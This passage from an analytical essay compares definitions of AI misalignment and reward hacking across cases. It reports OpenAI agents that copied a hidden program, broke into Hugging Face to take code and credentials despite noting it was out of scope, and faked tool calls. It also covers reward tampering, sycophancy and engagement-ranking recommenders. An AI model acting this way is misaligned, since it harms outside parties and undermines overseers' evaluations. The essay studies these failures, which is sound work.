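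The stricter sense of reward hacking, exploiting a misspecified reward, applies more clearly to the research model's training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library by testing inputs on a hidden copy. The agent instead gained access to the hidden program and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This is better evidence of a link with training than METR had for o3, because OpenAI could examine the training itself, but it doesn't show how much of the July attack those rewards caused.

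### Real targets mistaken for simulated ones

Anthropic has also reported incidents involving its models, and The Indian Express groups these with OpenAI's as "similar AI misalignment incidents". Whether a particular breach counts as misalignment can depend on what the model believed about its setting.

Cybersecurity tests often use simulated targets, but a configuration error can leave real ones within reach. Suppose a model broke into a real company because it mistook the company for part of the exercise. The model was trying to do what its evaluators wanted, so it was aligned but mistaken under Christiano's definition. The breach is a mistake under Google DeepMind's classification, and METR's wording excludes it because the model did not deliberately act against anyone's intentions. Only the outcome-based definition classifies this breach as misalignment, as it does the Hugging Face attack.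 If the model instead realised that the company was real, understood that its evaluators would object and carried on, it would be misaligned under all four approaches.

Two breaches could therefore deserve different verdicts even if they did the same damage.

A model might also be unsure whether its target is real. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is, and attacks without checking. The model doesn't know that it is harming a real company, so a definition that requires it to act "knowingly" seems to excuse it, although we would call a human tester who did this reckless. Christiano's definition handles the case better, because no evaluator wants to take a 30 percent risk of attacking an outsider, and a model trying to do what its evaluators wanted would stop and ask. A definition based on knowledge would need a rule about suspicion to handle the case equally well.

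### Großmann's argument about hindsight

Großmann argues that people can misuse even a definition based on intent if they decide what was intended after something has gone wrong. An intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and nobody can observe it directly. So people can nearly always find an intention that the system failed to satisfy. "Misaligned" then becomes a label for any failure, and no evidence could show that the label was wrong.

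He concludes that people should judge alignment against intentions or other targets fixed beforehand. Negligence in law similarly depends on what someone could have known when they acted, not just on whether things turned out badly. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2000. At the time, people would reasonably have considered this aligned. If Transformers caused severe harm to society decades later, a definition based on outcomes could make the system misaligned in retrospect. Such a definition also doesn't specify how long one must wait before the verdict is final.

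The Hugging Face incident easily passes his test in one respect. Before the runs began, OpenAI had specified the permitted method and set out to isolate the agents. The agents violated both conditions before they broke into Hugging Face, so one can call them misaligned without citing the harm. Their own remarks about scope also date from the time of the attack.

But several conflicting targets existed beforehand. The instructions required agents to use the intended vulnerability, while the scorer required only the correct flag, so an agent that submitted a computed flag would have met the scorer's target but not the one in the instructions. Fixing a target in advance doesn't determine which one to use. Großmann accepts that someone has to specify it, and here the choice is fairly easy because OpenAI was running the evaluation to measure a skill.

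The instructions, as Wijk and colleagues describe them, also leave out the worst part of the incident. They restricted how an agent could attack its assigned program, but Wijk and colleagues mention no rule against breaking into another company, perhaps because nobody thought one was necessary. The break-in might not violate the target if the target includes only what people wrote down. But if it includes everything OpenAI would have objected to, we seem to be reconstructing intentions after the event, which Großmann warns against.

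The best reply is that people can have a purpose beforehand without listing everything it rules out. An employer who sends someone to collect a parcel doesn't need to tell them not to break into a neighbour's house. We can check whether the verdict depends on hindsight by imagining the same conduct with a different outcome. Suppose Hugging Face had blocked every attempt. OpenAI would still have had reason to object, and the agents would still have written that the attack was out of scope, so the verdict would be the same. Now suppose that Transformers had never harmed anyone. Nobody would call their inventor misaligned, so the verdict in that example depends entirely on the later harm.

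This reply keeps most of what Großmann wants while allowing people to learn from results. OpenAI discovered that the boat's score was a poor measure only when it saw the boat circling, but it had wanted the boat to race all along. The check is less useful when people can't agree on what they would have objected to. A developer's attitude to burglary is easy to predict, but the interests of a whole society are much harder to specify in advance, and Großmann adds that AI systems may change what people value.

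The agents' written reasoning makes the answer to the fourth question clearer than in any of the earlier cases.

| Question | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | Yes. The scorer would have accepted a computed flag. The agents did not know this and tried to fool a stricter check that OpenAI had not implemented. |
| Did developers train the system on that measure? | The attack happened during an evaluation. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded similar cheating. |
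| Did the system act competently? | Yes, at breaking in and coordinating. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. |
| Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? | Yes. Agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, then joined it. |
| Did the system interfere with the measuring? | It tried to. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of transcripts, all of them small tests. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders used. |
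| Did anyone come to harm? | Yes. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and took private code and credentials. |

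## A recommender system that works as designed and causes social harm

A recommender system can harm people while doing exactly what its owner wants, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something OpenAI did not want. Recommenders choose the posts, videos or products that each person sees. Social media companies mostly build them to maximise engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Critics blame these systems for addiction and political polarisation.

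Engagement ranking orders posts by predicted engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweets, replies and lingering for at least two minutes. Suppose a platform gives a post one point for each expected like and ten for each expected reply, whether angry or friendly. A friend's holiday photo with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.3. An insult aimed at a political party, with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply, scores 0.6 and appears higher in the feed.

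### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, which helps separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. Users then rated both sets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

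The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
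| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean a random tweet from the algorithm was angrier than a random recent one about 63 percent of the time. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, although Twitter's own experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

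Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what each user wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a real platform might do better.

The users were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and some may have tired of rating tweets. More seriously, the study measured people's reactions right after they read a tweet, and those reactions may not last.

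Two experiments looked for longer effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes altering the feeds of X (formerly Twitter) users for a week. Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, those who saw fewer hostile political posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The paper equates these changes with three or more years of the usual trend in such feelings in the United States. But the study tested the researchers' own changes to the feed and did not compare X's algorithm with a feed without one.

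*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's chronological and algorithmic feeds among 4,965 users over about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current news in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on partisanship or hostility between parties. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in opinions, perhaps because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through it.

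There is good evidence that engagement ranking promoted hostile content, but much weaker evidence that it causes lasting polarisation. Whether the shift in opinions was harmful depends on one's politics.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has appealed and says that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, so the verdict is not direct evidence about ranking.

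### Misaligned with whom?

If the company that owns the recommender wants engagement, the recommender is aligned with the company. It also counts as aligned under Christiano's intent-based definition, with the company as the operator.

Whether the system is misaligned with its users depends on what we take as evidence of their wishes. Someone may spend twenty minutes reading a political argument and wish afterwards that they had never seen it. Economists would say the person's revealed preference, shown by behaviour, differs from their stated preference. Twitter's algorithm served revealed preferences, but for political tweets it served stated preferences worse than a chronological list did. Any effect on politics also reaches people who never use Twitter, and their preferences are not included in either kind.

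The company that owns the recommender presumably wants profit, and clicks are a proxy for it. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts can help retain users. If maximising clicks drives users away in the long run, the company has an ordinary faulty proxy, as OpenAI did with the boat race. The recommender is a new kind of case only if the company gets what it wants.

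### Three concepts of alignment

Jha and colleagues begin by observing that the word "alignment" describes a relation, so a definition has to specify both what is being aligned and what it should be aligned with. They distinguish three concepts, which differ in how they fill in these two parts.

| Concept | What is being aligned? | With what? | When is a system misaligned? | Verdict on the recommender |
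|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | Developers' intentions | When its outputs fall short of the most competent ones | Aligned, as far as it succeeds in winning engagement |
| Social judiciousness | A deployed system in its social setting | An external normative standard | When its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society | Misaligned, if it adds to addiction or polarisation |
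| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system optimises for | Targets that don't involve a takeover | When it optimises for undesirable effects in the world | Mostly outside the concept's concern |

Jha and colleagues describe recommenders that maximise clicks as possible successes for task reliability and failures of social judiciousness. Their definition of takeover avoidance concerns whether a system optimises for an undesirable effect in the world. A program that ranks each post by its expected clicks may worsen polarisation without optimising for it. A recommender that planned months ahead and chose posts to make users angrier, because angry users click more, would be optimising for such an effect. It would be misaligned by this definition, even though it had no prospect of taking over anything.

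A developer can assess the ranking program's task reliability by its performance at the task, but its social judiciousness also depends on the posts available, the people reading them and how the company uses the program. The same program might be harmless on a recipe website, where there are few political insults to promote.

### How the concepts can conflict

Jha and colleagues argue that the concepts conflict as well as differ, and give the example of a model that hallucinates less. People concerned with AI takeover worry that the model's better grasp of the facts, including facts about its own situation, might help it deceive its overseers or deliberately fail their tests. In their view, fewer hallucinations may be undesirable unless developers also add specific safeguards.

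This is an argument about what might happen, not a measurement. Jha and colleagues list as an open question how much reducing hallucination increases the capabilities a scheming model would need.

A conflict can also arise because it is easier to check that a system does one thing we want than that it avoids everything we don't want. Clicks are easy to count, but detecting a recommender's effects on society takes large experiments. Similarly, training a language model to do better at mathematics can raise its hallucination rate, as happened with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with GPT-4.5.

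Jha and colleagues argue that no single ideal, however broad, can unify the three concerns if an intervention advances one and sets back another. They compare the concerns to "red all over" and "green all over", which cannot both be true of the same thing.

By the same reasoning, a healthy heart and a healthy liver could not both be parts of health, because a drug can help the heart and damage the liver. A system could also, in principle, be accurate, do no damage to society and have no tendency to seize control, whereas nothing can be red and green all over. The hallucination example shows that progress towards one goal can set back another, but the goals could still be parts of a larger one. The better evidence for separate concepts is that people disagree about what has to be aligned.

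Jha and colleagues answer some other objections more convincingly:

- Someone might say that the disagreements are only about values. But almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so many researchers who give it low priority must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.
- The concepts might rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models can serve more than one of them. But an auditor could test whether a model can copy itself when the regulator was worried about demographic bias. This shows that the concepts need different tests, but not how often they conflict.
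- The argument uses no surveys or citation counts. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers have to distinguish the concepts before they can measure conflicts between them. One citation study found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite their own communities, which doesn't show whether their aims conflict.

They mainly recommend that researchers state what they are aligning and with what. They suggest narrower terms, such as "preference alignment" for experiments on the apparent preferences of current models, and separate pools of reviewers at conferences. They also want researchers to acknowledge disagreements about method, including how much speculation is acceptable, and to distinguish a social goal from the model property they are studying. For example, making a model less sycophantic might protect people from false beliefs, but it might also give its developer more power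 over what people believe.

They also ask researchers to explain the differences to policymakers. The European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent", but its discussion of audits does not separate the three concepts. Under these recommendations, a company that described its recommender as aligned would have to add "with our engagement targets", and the claim would be much less reassuring. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly describes how technical stand-ins for alignment, such as learning from people's preferences, fall short of the moral meaning the word suggests.

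### Separating the aims

*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) draws finer distinctions among the aims of alignment, which include safety, ethics, legality and serving the user's intent. In one of its stories, everyone agrees on the correct moral theory and builds it into household robots. A robot sent out for a family's groceries never comes back, because the theory requires it to help people in greater need. The robot fails its user by acting morally, whereas the recommender does what its owner wants and may fail everyone else.

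Baum also asks who judges alignment, and whether they judge only the result or also how the system achieved it. Suppose Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant, and the assistant gets one by threatening the manager. If Peter approves, the assistant is aligned with him in both result and methods, but its methods are badly misaligned by society's standards.

His general definition measures alignment relative to an aim and a particular standard for that aim. A system is more aligned when a larger share of its behaviour in relevant situations meets the standard. Twitter's algorithm could therefore be well aligned with its users when judged by what they click on, but less so when judged by what they say they want.

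The definition works less well for polarisation. Each post the recommender shows may be acceptable by itself, but millions of them together may cause harm. Nearly 100 percent of recommendations could be acceptable despite this harm, so the standard would have to cover a whole pattern of recommendations.

Baum defines safety as the absence of harmful malfunctions, so a system that does harm by working as intended can still count as safe. A recommender could then be safe but unethical. However, he also describes a safe system as one that does no harm beyond what its purpose requires. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile posts down the feed. If that result holds for a whole platform, some of the harm is unnecessary, and the recommender looks unsafe by Baum's second description.

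### Ambiguity or family resemblance?

Ambiguous words and family-resemblance words can both apply to things with little in common, but they produce different kinds of disagreement. On Wittgenstein's account, "game" is a family-resemblance word that expresses one concept. Two people who know everything about a child throwing a ball at a wall can still disagree about whether it is a game, even if neither uses the word in a special sense. With an ambiguous word, the disagreement disappears once both people explain what they mean.

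Suppose an engineer calls the recommender aligned and a sociologist calls it misaligned. They could agree that it maximises engagement and that it makes politics more hostile. Once they explained what they meant by "aligned", each could accept that the other's statement was true in that sense. They might still disagree about what the company should do, but no longer about whether the word applies. This suggests that the word is ambiguous between several related concepts, rather than naming a single concept whose cases are linked by family resemblance.

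However, some words work this way without being ambiguous. "Legal" means "permitted by the relevant law" in both Nevada and Utah, although casino gambling is legal only in Nevada. Baum's definition treats "aligned" similarly, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) presents value alignment as a class of problems with a common structure. The recommender case fits this account nearly as well as it fits ambiguity. Ambiguity fits slightly better because the engineer and the sociologist apply different standards to different things: the engineer assesses a program, while the sociologist assesses the program together with its users and its owner.

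There is also a case for keeping "AI alignment" as a broad name for a field. Learning that someone works on ethics is informative, even though "ethics" covers both the nature of moral truth and the allocation of donated organs. But a useful name for a field need not correspond to a single property. As a description of a particular recommender, "aligned" is incomplete unless the speaker says what the system is aligned with.

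This evidence is only about "alignment", so "reward hacking" could still work differently. Separating the concepts also doesn't guarantee that each has a neat definition. Social judiciousness, for example, covers addiction, polarisation and racial bias, which may have little in common except that people object to them.

| Question | Recommender system |
|---|---|
| Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | Not from what the owner wanted, if that was engagement. For political tweets, it differed from what users said they wanted. |
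| Did developers train the system on that measure? | Yes. They built it to predict engagement and rank posts accordingly. |
| Did the system act competently? | Yes. Engagement rose when people switched to the algorithm. |
| Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? | There is no sign of it. It predicted engagement, not effects on society. |
| Did the system interfere with the measuring? | No. The platform recorded real engagement, although the feed also influenced which accounts people followed. |
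| Did anyone come to harm? | Probably. Readers felt angrier and thought worse of their opponents, but lasting polarisation is unproven, and Meta disputes the verdict on addiction. |

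## What the cases share and whether one definition can cover them

The table below gives the answers to the six questions for each case. The row for emergent misalignment covers training on insecure code.

| Case | Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | Training on that measure? | Competent? | Represented its conduct as unwanted? | Interfered with measuring? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
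| Boat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign | No | No |
| Traffic controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign | No | No |
| CoinRun agent | No | Yes | Yes | No sign | No | No |
| Models cheating on stated tasks | Yes | Not on METR's scores | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No | No |
| Reward tampering | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Only on the narrow behaviour | Usually | Unknown | No | No |
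| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Not in the evaluation | Yes | Yes | Tried to | Yes |
| Recommender | Not from what its owner wanted | Yes | Yes | No sign | No | Probably |

Competence comes closest to being a feature all the cases share. Every system was good at something, even if only at collecting points. But a boat that wins its races is also competent, so competence can't distinguish these failures from successes. It also appears in every case partly because of how researchers choose their examples. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires capability, and the standard tests of emergent misalignment exclude incoherent answers.

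The CoinRun agent and the attack on Hugging Face have the least in common. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward, gave no sign of knowing that anything was wrong, did not tamper with its score and hurt nobody. The attack differs on all four points. Emergent misalignment shares almost as little with the attack. The boat and the CoinRun agent match on five answers out of six, yet researchers use them as standard examples of opposite failures. A designer can tell what to repair from the one answer that differs, so counting matches is a poor guide to how alike two cases are.

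Some answers depend on how one describes the case. The recommender's measure differed from what users said they wanted, though perhaps not from what its owner wanted. Whether the CoinRun agent's feedback was flawed depends on whether the feedback only had to reward collecting coins or also had to reward collecting them for the right reason. Whether a model counts as competent also depends on the description, since it can be very good at cheating on a task it can't do.

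### A measure that departs from what was wanted

One possible single definition is that a system works to raise a faulty measure, one that ranks some conduct differently than people would. This covers the six rows that begin with "yes". It misses the CoinRun agent, as well as emergent misalignment from insecure code, where the researchers deliberately supplied bad examples.

It also covers successes, since the CoastRunners score would have been just as faulty if the agent had won every race. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* has a related problem because it measures "policy misalignment" as the average absolute gap between proxy and true reward. A cleaning robot that did excellent work out of its camera's view and earned no proxy reward for it would therefore count as badly misaligned.

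The obvious fix is to require a bad result, which Laidlaw and colleagues judge against a base policy. This excludes the winning boat, but someone has to choose the base policy, and the definition no longer covers a finished model that cheats on an unfamiliar test.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) offers a way to keep the distinction between proxy and true reward by applying it to prompts. A user has an intention I and writes a prompt P, which leaves out much of what the user assumed or had already rejected. The paper treats P as the proxy reward and I as the true reward, so a model that satisfies P to the letter while violating I is reward hacking. It describes this failure as identical in structure to reward hacking in training.

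The parallel is useful but inexact. Suppose a user asks for a short summary, expecting three sentences, and gets ten. The model has followed the prompt and missed the intention, but this is an ordinary misunderstanding. The proposal also misses some of the clearest cheats. Roth and colleagues found models that cheated at games after their instructions had forbidden it. Those models violated both the prompt and the intention, but satisfied the game's test for winning. A defender of the proposal could count that test as the proxy instead, but would then need a rule for deciding which of the many things in a model's context is the proxy.

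*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) applies the same idea to misalignment in general. In its account, the alignment problem arises when a reward function doesn't fully reflect how people would judge a system's behaviour. Let Rₐ be a function that gives 1 to a sequence of behaviour that is aligned with human interests and 0 to any other. A reward function R is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy whose return on R is within ε of the maximum produces, with probability 1 − δ, a sequence for which Rₐ is 1. If δ is 0.05, such a policy has to produce an aligned sequence 95 percent of the time.

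The boat's score fails the definition because circling earned more than racing could. But the definition doesn't help with CoinRun. In the training levels, an agent that ran to the end got the coin, so its behaviour would pass. In the test levels, the agent's return was far below the maximum, and the definition doesn't cover such policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest that unhackability could serve as a notion of being "aligned enough", but this has the same gap, because CoinRun's reward passes that test and the agent still ignored the coin. Both definitions apply to the reward function, whereas the fault lay in what the agent had learned from it.

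### Departure from the intentions of the person in charge

Under another candidate definition, a system is misaligned if its behaviour departs from what its operator intended. This covers CoinRun as well as the boat, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. It misses the recommender if the owner wants only engagement. Oddly, it may also miss cases of emergent misalignment, because researchers who study the effect often set out to produce it. A model that tells users to electrocute themselves may be doing what its developers intended, and so would not count as misaligned.

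The definition covers ordinary bugs. Suppose a payroll program pays everyone twice in February because a programmer mistyped a date. The program fits the definition because the employer didn't intend this, but few people would call it misaligned. The definition also covers a chatbot that gets a sum wrong only because it isn't good enough at arithmetic.

Christiano's version depends on whether the system is trying to do what the operator wants, so it excludes the payroll program and the honest mistake. To apply it, we need to say what "trying" means for a system such as the boat. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, but as Marklund and colleagues point out, the Langosco definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a low reward and doesn't formally specify what counts as low.

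Christiano's version also leaves out whether the system succeeds in helping, which many researchers want alignment to include. *Truthful AI* (2021) adopts this definition and notes that a system that intends to help may not actually help, but for most of its discussion it assumes that an aligned system succeeds. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) make competence, meaning the knowledge, skills or behaviours that a model needs for its purpose, one of three dimensions of alignment. For them, an incompetent answer is a failure of alignment, so it isn't a counterexample to a definition of misalignment that covers such answers.

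The opposite problem arises when a system faithfully obeys a harmful order. *Truthful AI* accepts that a system could be aligned with a principal who wants to deceive other people. A definition that counts serving a fraudster well as misalignment has to consider the victims' intentions too. But if it considers the intentions of everyone affected, these will often conflict, and no system can satisfy them all.

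### The structural definition

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by Travis LaCroix, builds such conflicts into its definition. It starts from the principal-agent model, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have different aims and usually knows things the principal doesn't. Researchers in economics and law studied this kind of alignment before AI researchers did, as *Positive AI* (2023) notes.

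A car owner who hires a mechanic, for example, can't watch the repair, so she doesn't know whether he replaced the part or only said so. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. She also couldn't tell how skilled he was before hiring him, which is hidden information, or adverse selection. Even if she sees that he did a poor job, she may be unable to prove it in court, which is non-verifiability.

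In the idealised model, conflicting aims do no damage by themselves. If the owner knew everything the mechanic knew, she could offer a contract that made careful work his best option, even if he would rather do as little as possible. Problems can also arise without conflicting aims. Both may want a safe car and still end up with a bad repair because one of them lacked a fact the other had. LaCroix argues that AI differs in one respect, because an AI system has no values except the objective people give it, and since nobody can specify an objective completely, a faulty one is enough to cause misalignment.

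His structural definition treats value alignment as a problem that can arise when a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent, if the agent's objective function is misaligned with the principal's true objective or if one has information the other lacks. From this he derives three axes along which things can go wrong: objectives, information and principals. He includes principals because developers, users and bystanders may want different things.

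The table compares this definition with the two simpler candidates before any revision. LaCroix himself made some of the placements on the axes, such as reward hacking under objectives and inner alignment under information. The others extend his scheme.

| Case | Faulty measure | Departure from the operator's intentions | Structural definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Yes | Yes | Yes, objectives |
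| Traffic controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, objectives |
| CoinRun agent | No | Yes | Yes, information |
| Models cheating on stated tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, objectives and information |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Yes, objectives |
| Reward tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes, objectives and information |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Depends on what the researchers wanted | Yes, information |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, though the break-in earned no points | Yes | Yes, objectives and information |
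| Recommender | Not for its owner | No | Yes, if users and the public are principals |

The structural definition covers the most cases, but it has two problems. Clause (a) is circular because it uses the word "misaligned", though writing "differs from" instead would easily fix this. Clause (b) is a more serious problem because it is sufficient by itself and almost every modern AI system satisfies it. LaCroix praises AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as the sort of system that lends itself to full alignment. Yet he also says that deep neural networks are largely inscrutable to people, so AlphaFold's users face an informational asymmetry too.

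In LaCroix's definition, the problem *can* arise whenever either condition holds. This wording only identifies situations in which misalignment is possible, so it doesn't classify AlphaFold as misaligned, but it doesn't classify the boat as misaligned either. Elsewhere in the paper, LaCroix writes that misalignment emerges "whenever" either condition holds. That wording does classify each case, but it wrongly classifies AlphaFold as misaligned.

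A defender of the definition could require that the asymmetry cause the agent to act against the principal's objective. This would exclude AlphaFold when it works well. But the definition would then depend on whether the agent departs from what the principal wanted, as the intention-based definition does, and the asymmetry would be one cause of that departure.

If the recommender ranks posts by a short formula that the platform's engineers fully understand, and the formula gives the company what it wants, neither clause applies to the company. LaCroix can then count the system as misaligned only by treating the people it affects as principals, which he does. But most of them never delegated anything to it, so "principal" no longer means what it does in economics.

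LaCroix could reply that he aimed to diagnose problems and decide which institutions should deal with them, not to sort cases into two groups. The three axes serve that purpose well. For example, an auditor who can't inspect a system needs access, while a community harmed by a system that works as designed needs some say over the design. He has found a useful way to organise the causes of misalignment, but not a condition that all its instances meet.

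### Misalignment as a matter of degree

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, drop the idea that a system either is or isn't misaligned. They measure misalignment within a population, which may include people, companies and AI systems. Each agent has a goal in each "problem area", such as buying groceries, and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about that area. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c, also from 0 to 1. Misalignment in one area p is then

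M(p) = the average, over all pairs of agents a and b, of c(a, b) × √(wₐ × w_b).

The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights, so if one agent doesn't care about the area at all, the pair contributes nothing.

Their worked example is a shop whose app recommends products. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases (weight 0.6), the retailer wants to clear its stock (weight 0.7), and the recommender maximises the value of each order (weight 1.0).

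| Pair | Conflict | Geometric mean of weights | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The average of the three products is 0.42. For groceries, where all three agents benefit from a quick and convenient order, the score is 0.09. Averaging the two areas gives an overall score of 0.26. Kierans and colleagues chose the goals, weights and conflict values themselves, so the example illustrates the method and doesn't measure a real shop.

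This approach handles the social media recommender better than the intention-based definition because it lets one system be aligned with some people and misaligned with others. In an earlier version of the paper, Kierans and colleagues (2024) observed that Facebook's system is largely aligned with shareholders on the company's value. It may even be aligned with Russian propagandists who benefit from it.

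But the formula gives strange results when one side is small. Take the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and add 99,300 people who all wanted them to stop. Suppose that the two goals conflict completely and everyone cares as much as possible. The score is

2 × 700 × 99,300 / (100,000 × 99,999) ≈ 0.014,

which is close to perfect alignment. Nearly every randomly chosen pair consists of two people who agree. By contrast, 100,000 people who split evenly over where to hold a festival would score about 0.5, with no AI involved. The formula therefore misses the most serious case in the table and admits an ordinary disagreement among people. Kierans and colleagues welcome the second result, since they regard misalignment as primarily a human problem. The first is harder to accept.

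Averaging over problem areas can hide a serious conflict too. Kierans and colleagues also apply the formula to a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian, using eight areas that include collisions, speed and stop signs. When one car and one pedestrian conflict completely over how to avoid an accident, the paper's weights give a misalignment score of 0.70 for hitting the pedestrian but only 0.21 overall.

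A defender could count only the pairs that include the AI system. Every such pair in the Hugging Face example, apart from pairs of attacking agents, then scores 1. For household goods, the recommender would score 0.47, the average of 0.70 and 0.25. The score then describes the AI system, as most people expect it to, but it depends heavily on whom we compare the system with. A system that faithfully carries out a fraud scores 0 if we compare it only with the fraudster, and higher if we include the victims.

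The formula also needs someone to supply the goals, and Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn them. This is hardest for systems such as the CoinRun agent, whose goal was itself in doubt. Kierans and colleagues start by asking where "not very well aligned" ends and "misaligned" begins, but a score doesn't set that boundary. The maximum score depends on the number of groups. In a large population, it is about 0.5 with two groups of equal size and about 0.75 with four.

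LaCroix goes further and argues that degrees of misalignment are impossible to measure for complex objectives. If we had a reliable measure of the gap between a proxy and the true objective, he says, we could use it to design a better proxy. This seems too strong, because a measure can be good enough for comparing systems without being good enough to optimise. For example, a survey might show that users regret using one feed more than another, even if it would stop being reliable once a company trained its feed on the answers.

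### A definition or a form for definitions?

The candidates share a pattern in which x departs from a target y, set by z, when judged under conditions c. Jha and colleagues cover x and y when they ask what people are aligning and with what. The other two, z and c, matter because the verdicts on the boat, the CoinRun agent and the recommender would each be different if someone else set the target or the conditions changed. For example, the CoinRun agent looks aligned if c includes only its training levels.

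All nine cases fit the pattern, but so do the payroll program, whose February payments differ from what the employer wants, and a train running ten minutes behind the railway's timetable. As long as anything can fill the four places, the pattern excludes almost nothing, so it can't define misalignment.

A pattern with places to fill can still be a definition. "Taller than" needs two things to compare, and the test is the same for people, trees and buildings. But in this pattern, "departs from" stands for different tests. For the boat, it means scoring badly on what the designers wanted. For Christiano, it means trying to do something else, and a system may be trying to do the right thing and still score badly. For a critic of social media, it means contributing to a bad trend, which a recommender can do without trying to and while scoring well.

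Limiting x to the goals of an AI system would give a single test. This would exclude the payroll program and the train, but it would also exclude the social conception of alignment, in which x includes the people who use the system. Keeping that conception requires more than one test, so the pattern is best understood as a form that several definitions fit.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists six proposed candidates for the target y alone, including instructions, intentions, preferences and values. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines alignment while leaving open which kind of preference matters, whose preferences count and how to combine them when people disagree. It says that progress should be possible without certainty on these questions, but that training a system may implicitly favour some answers. The form is useful because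 it makes such choices explicit, and a company that fills in all four places has made a claim that other people can check.

### How the two concepts relate

Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking is a type of misalignment or the reverse. LaCroix lists reward hacking as one way objectives can be misaligned. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* lists six kinds of reward hacking, including "objective misalignment", which it describes as systematic deviation in behaviour. The second classification is hard to defend because the CoinRun agent deviated systematically without exploiting anything.

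If misalignment means conduct that departs from what the developer wanted, all reward hacking is misaligned, because a strategy that the developer welcomed wouldn't be a hack. The CoinRun agent and the model trained on insecure code are also misaligned in this sense, though neither hacked a reward.

If misalignment means having the wrong goals, neither misalignment nor reward hacking includes the other. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, TurnTrout argues that a model which games a specification need not have reward as its goal. It might overwrite a test because training reinforced the habit. A commenter on the post doubts that there is a natural distinction between gaming a specification and hacking a reward, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that cheating is poor evidence of a system's ultimate goals.

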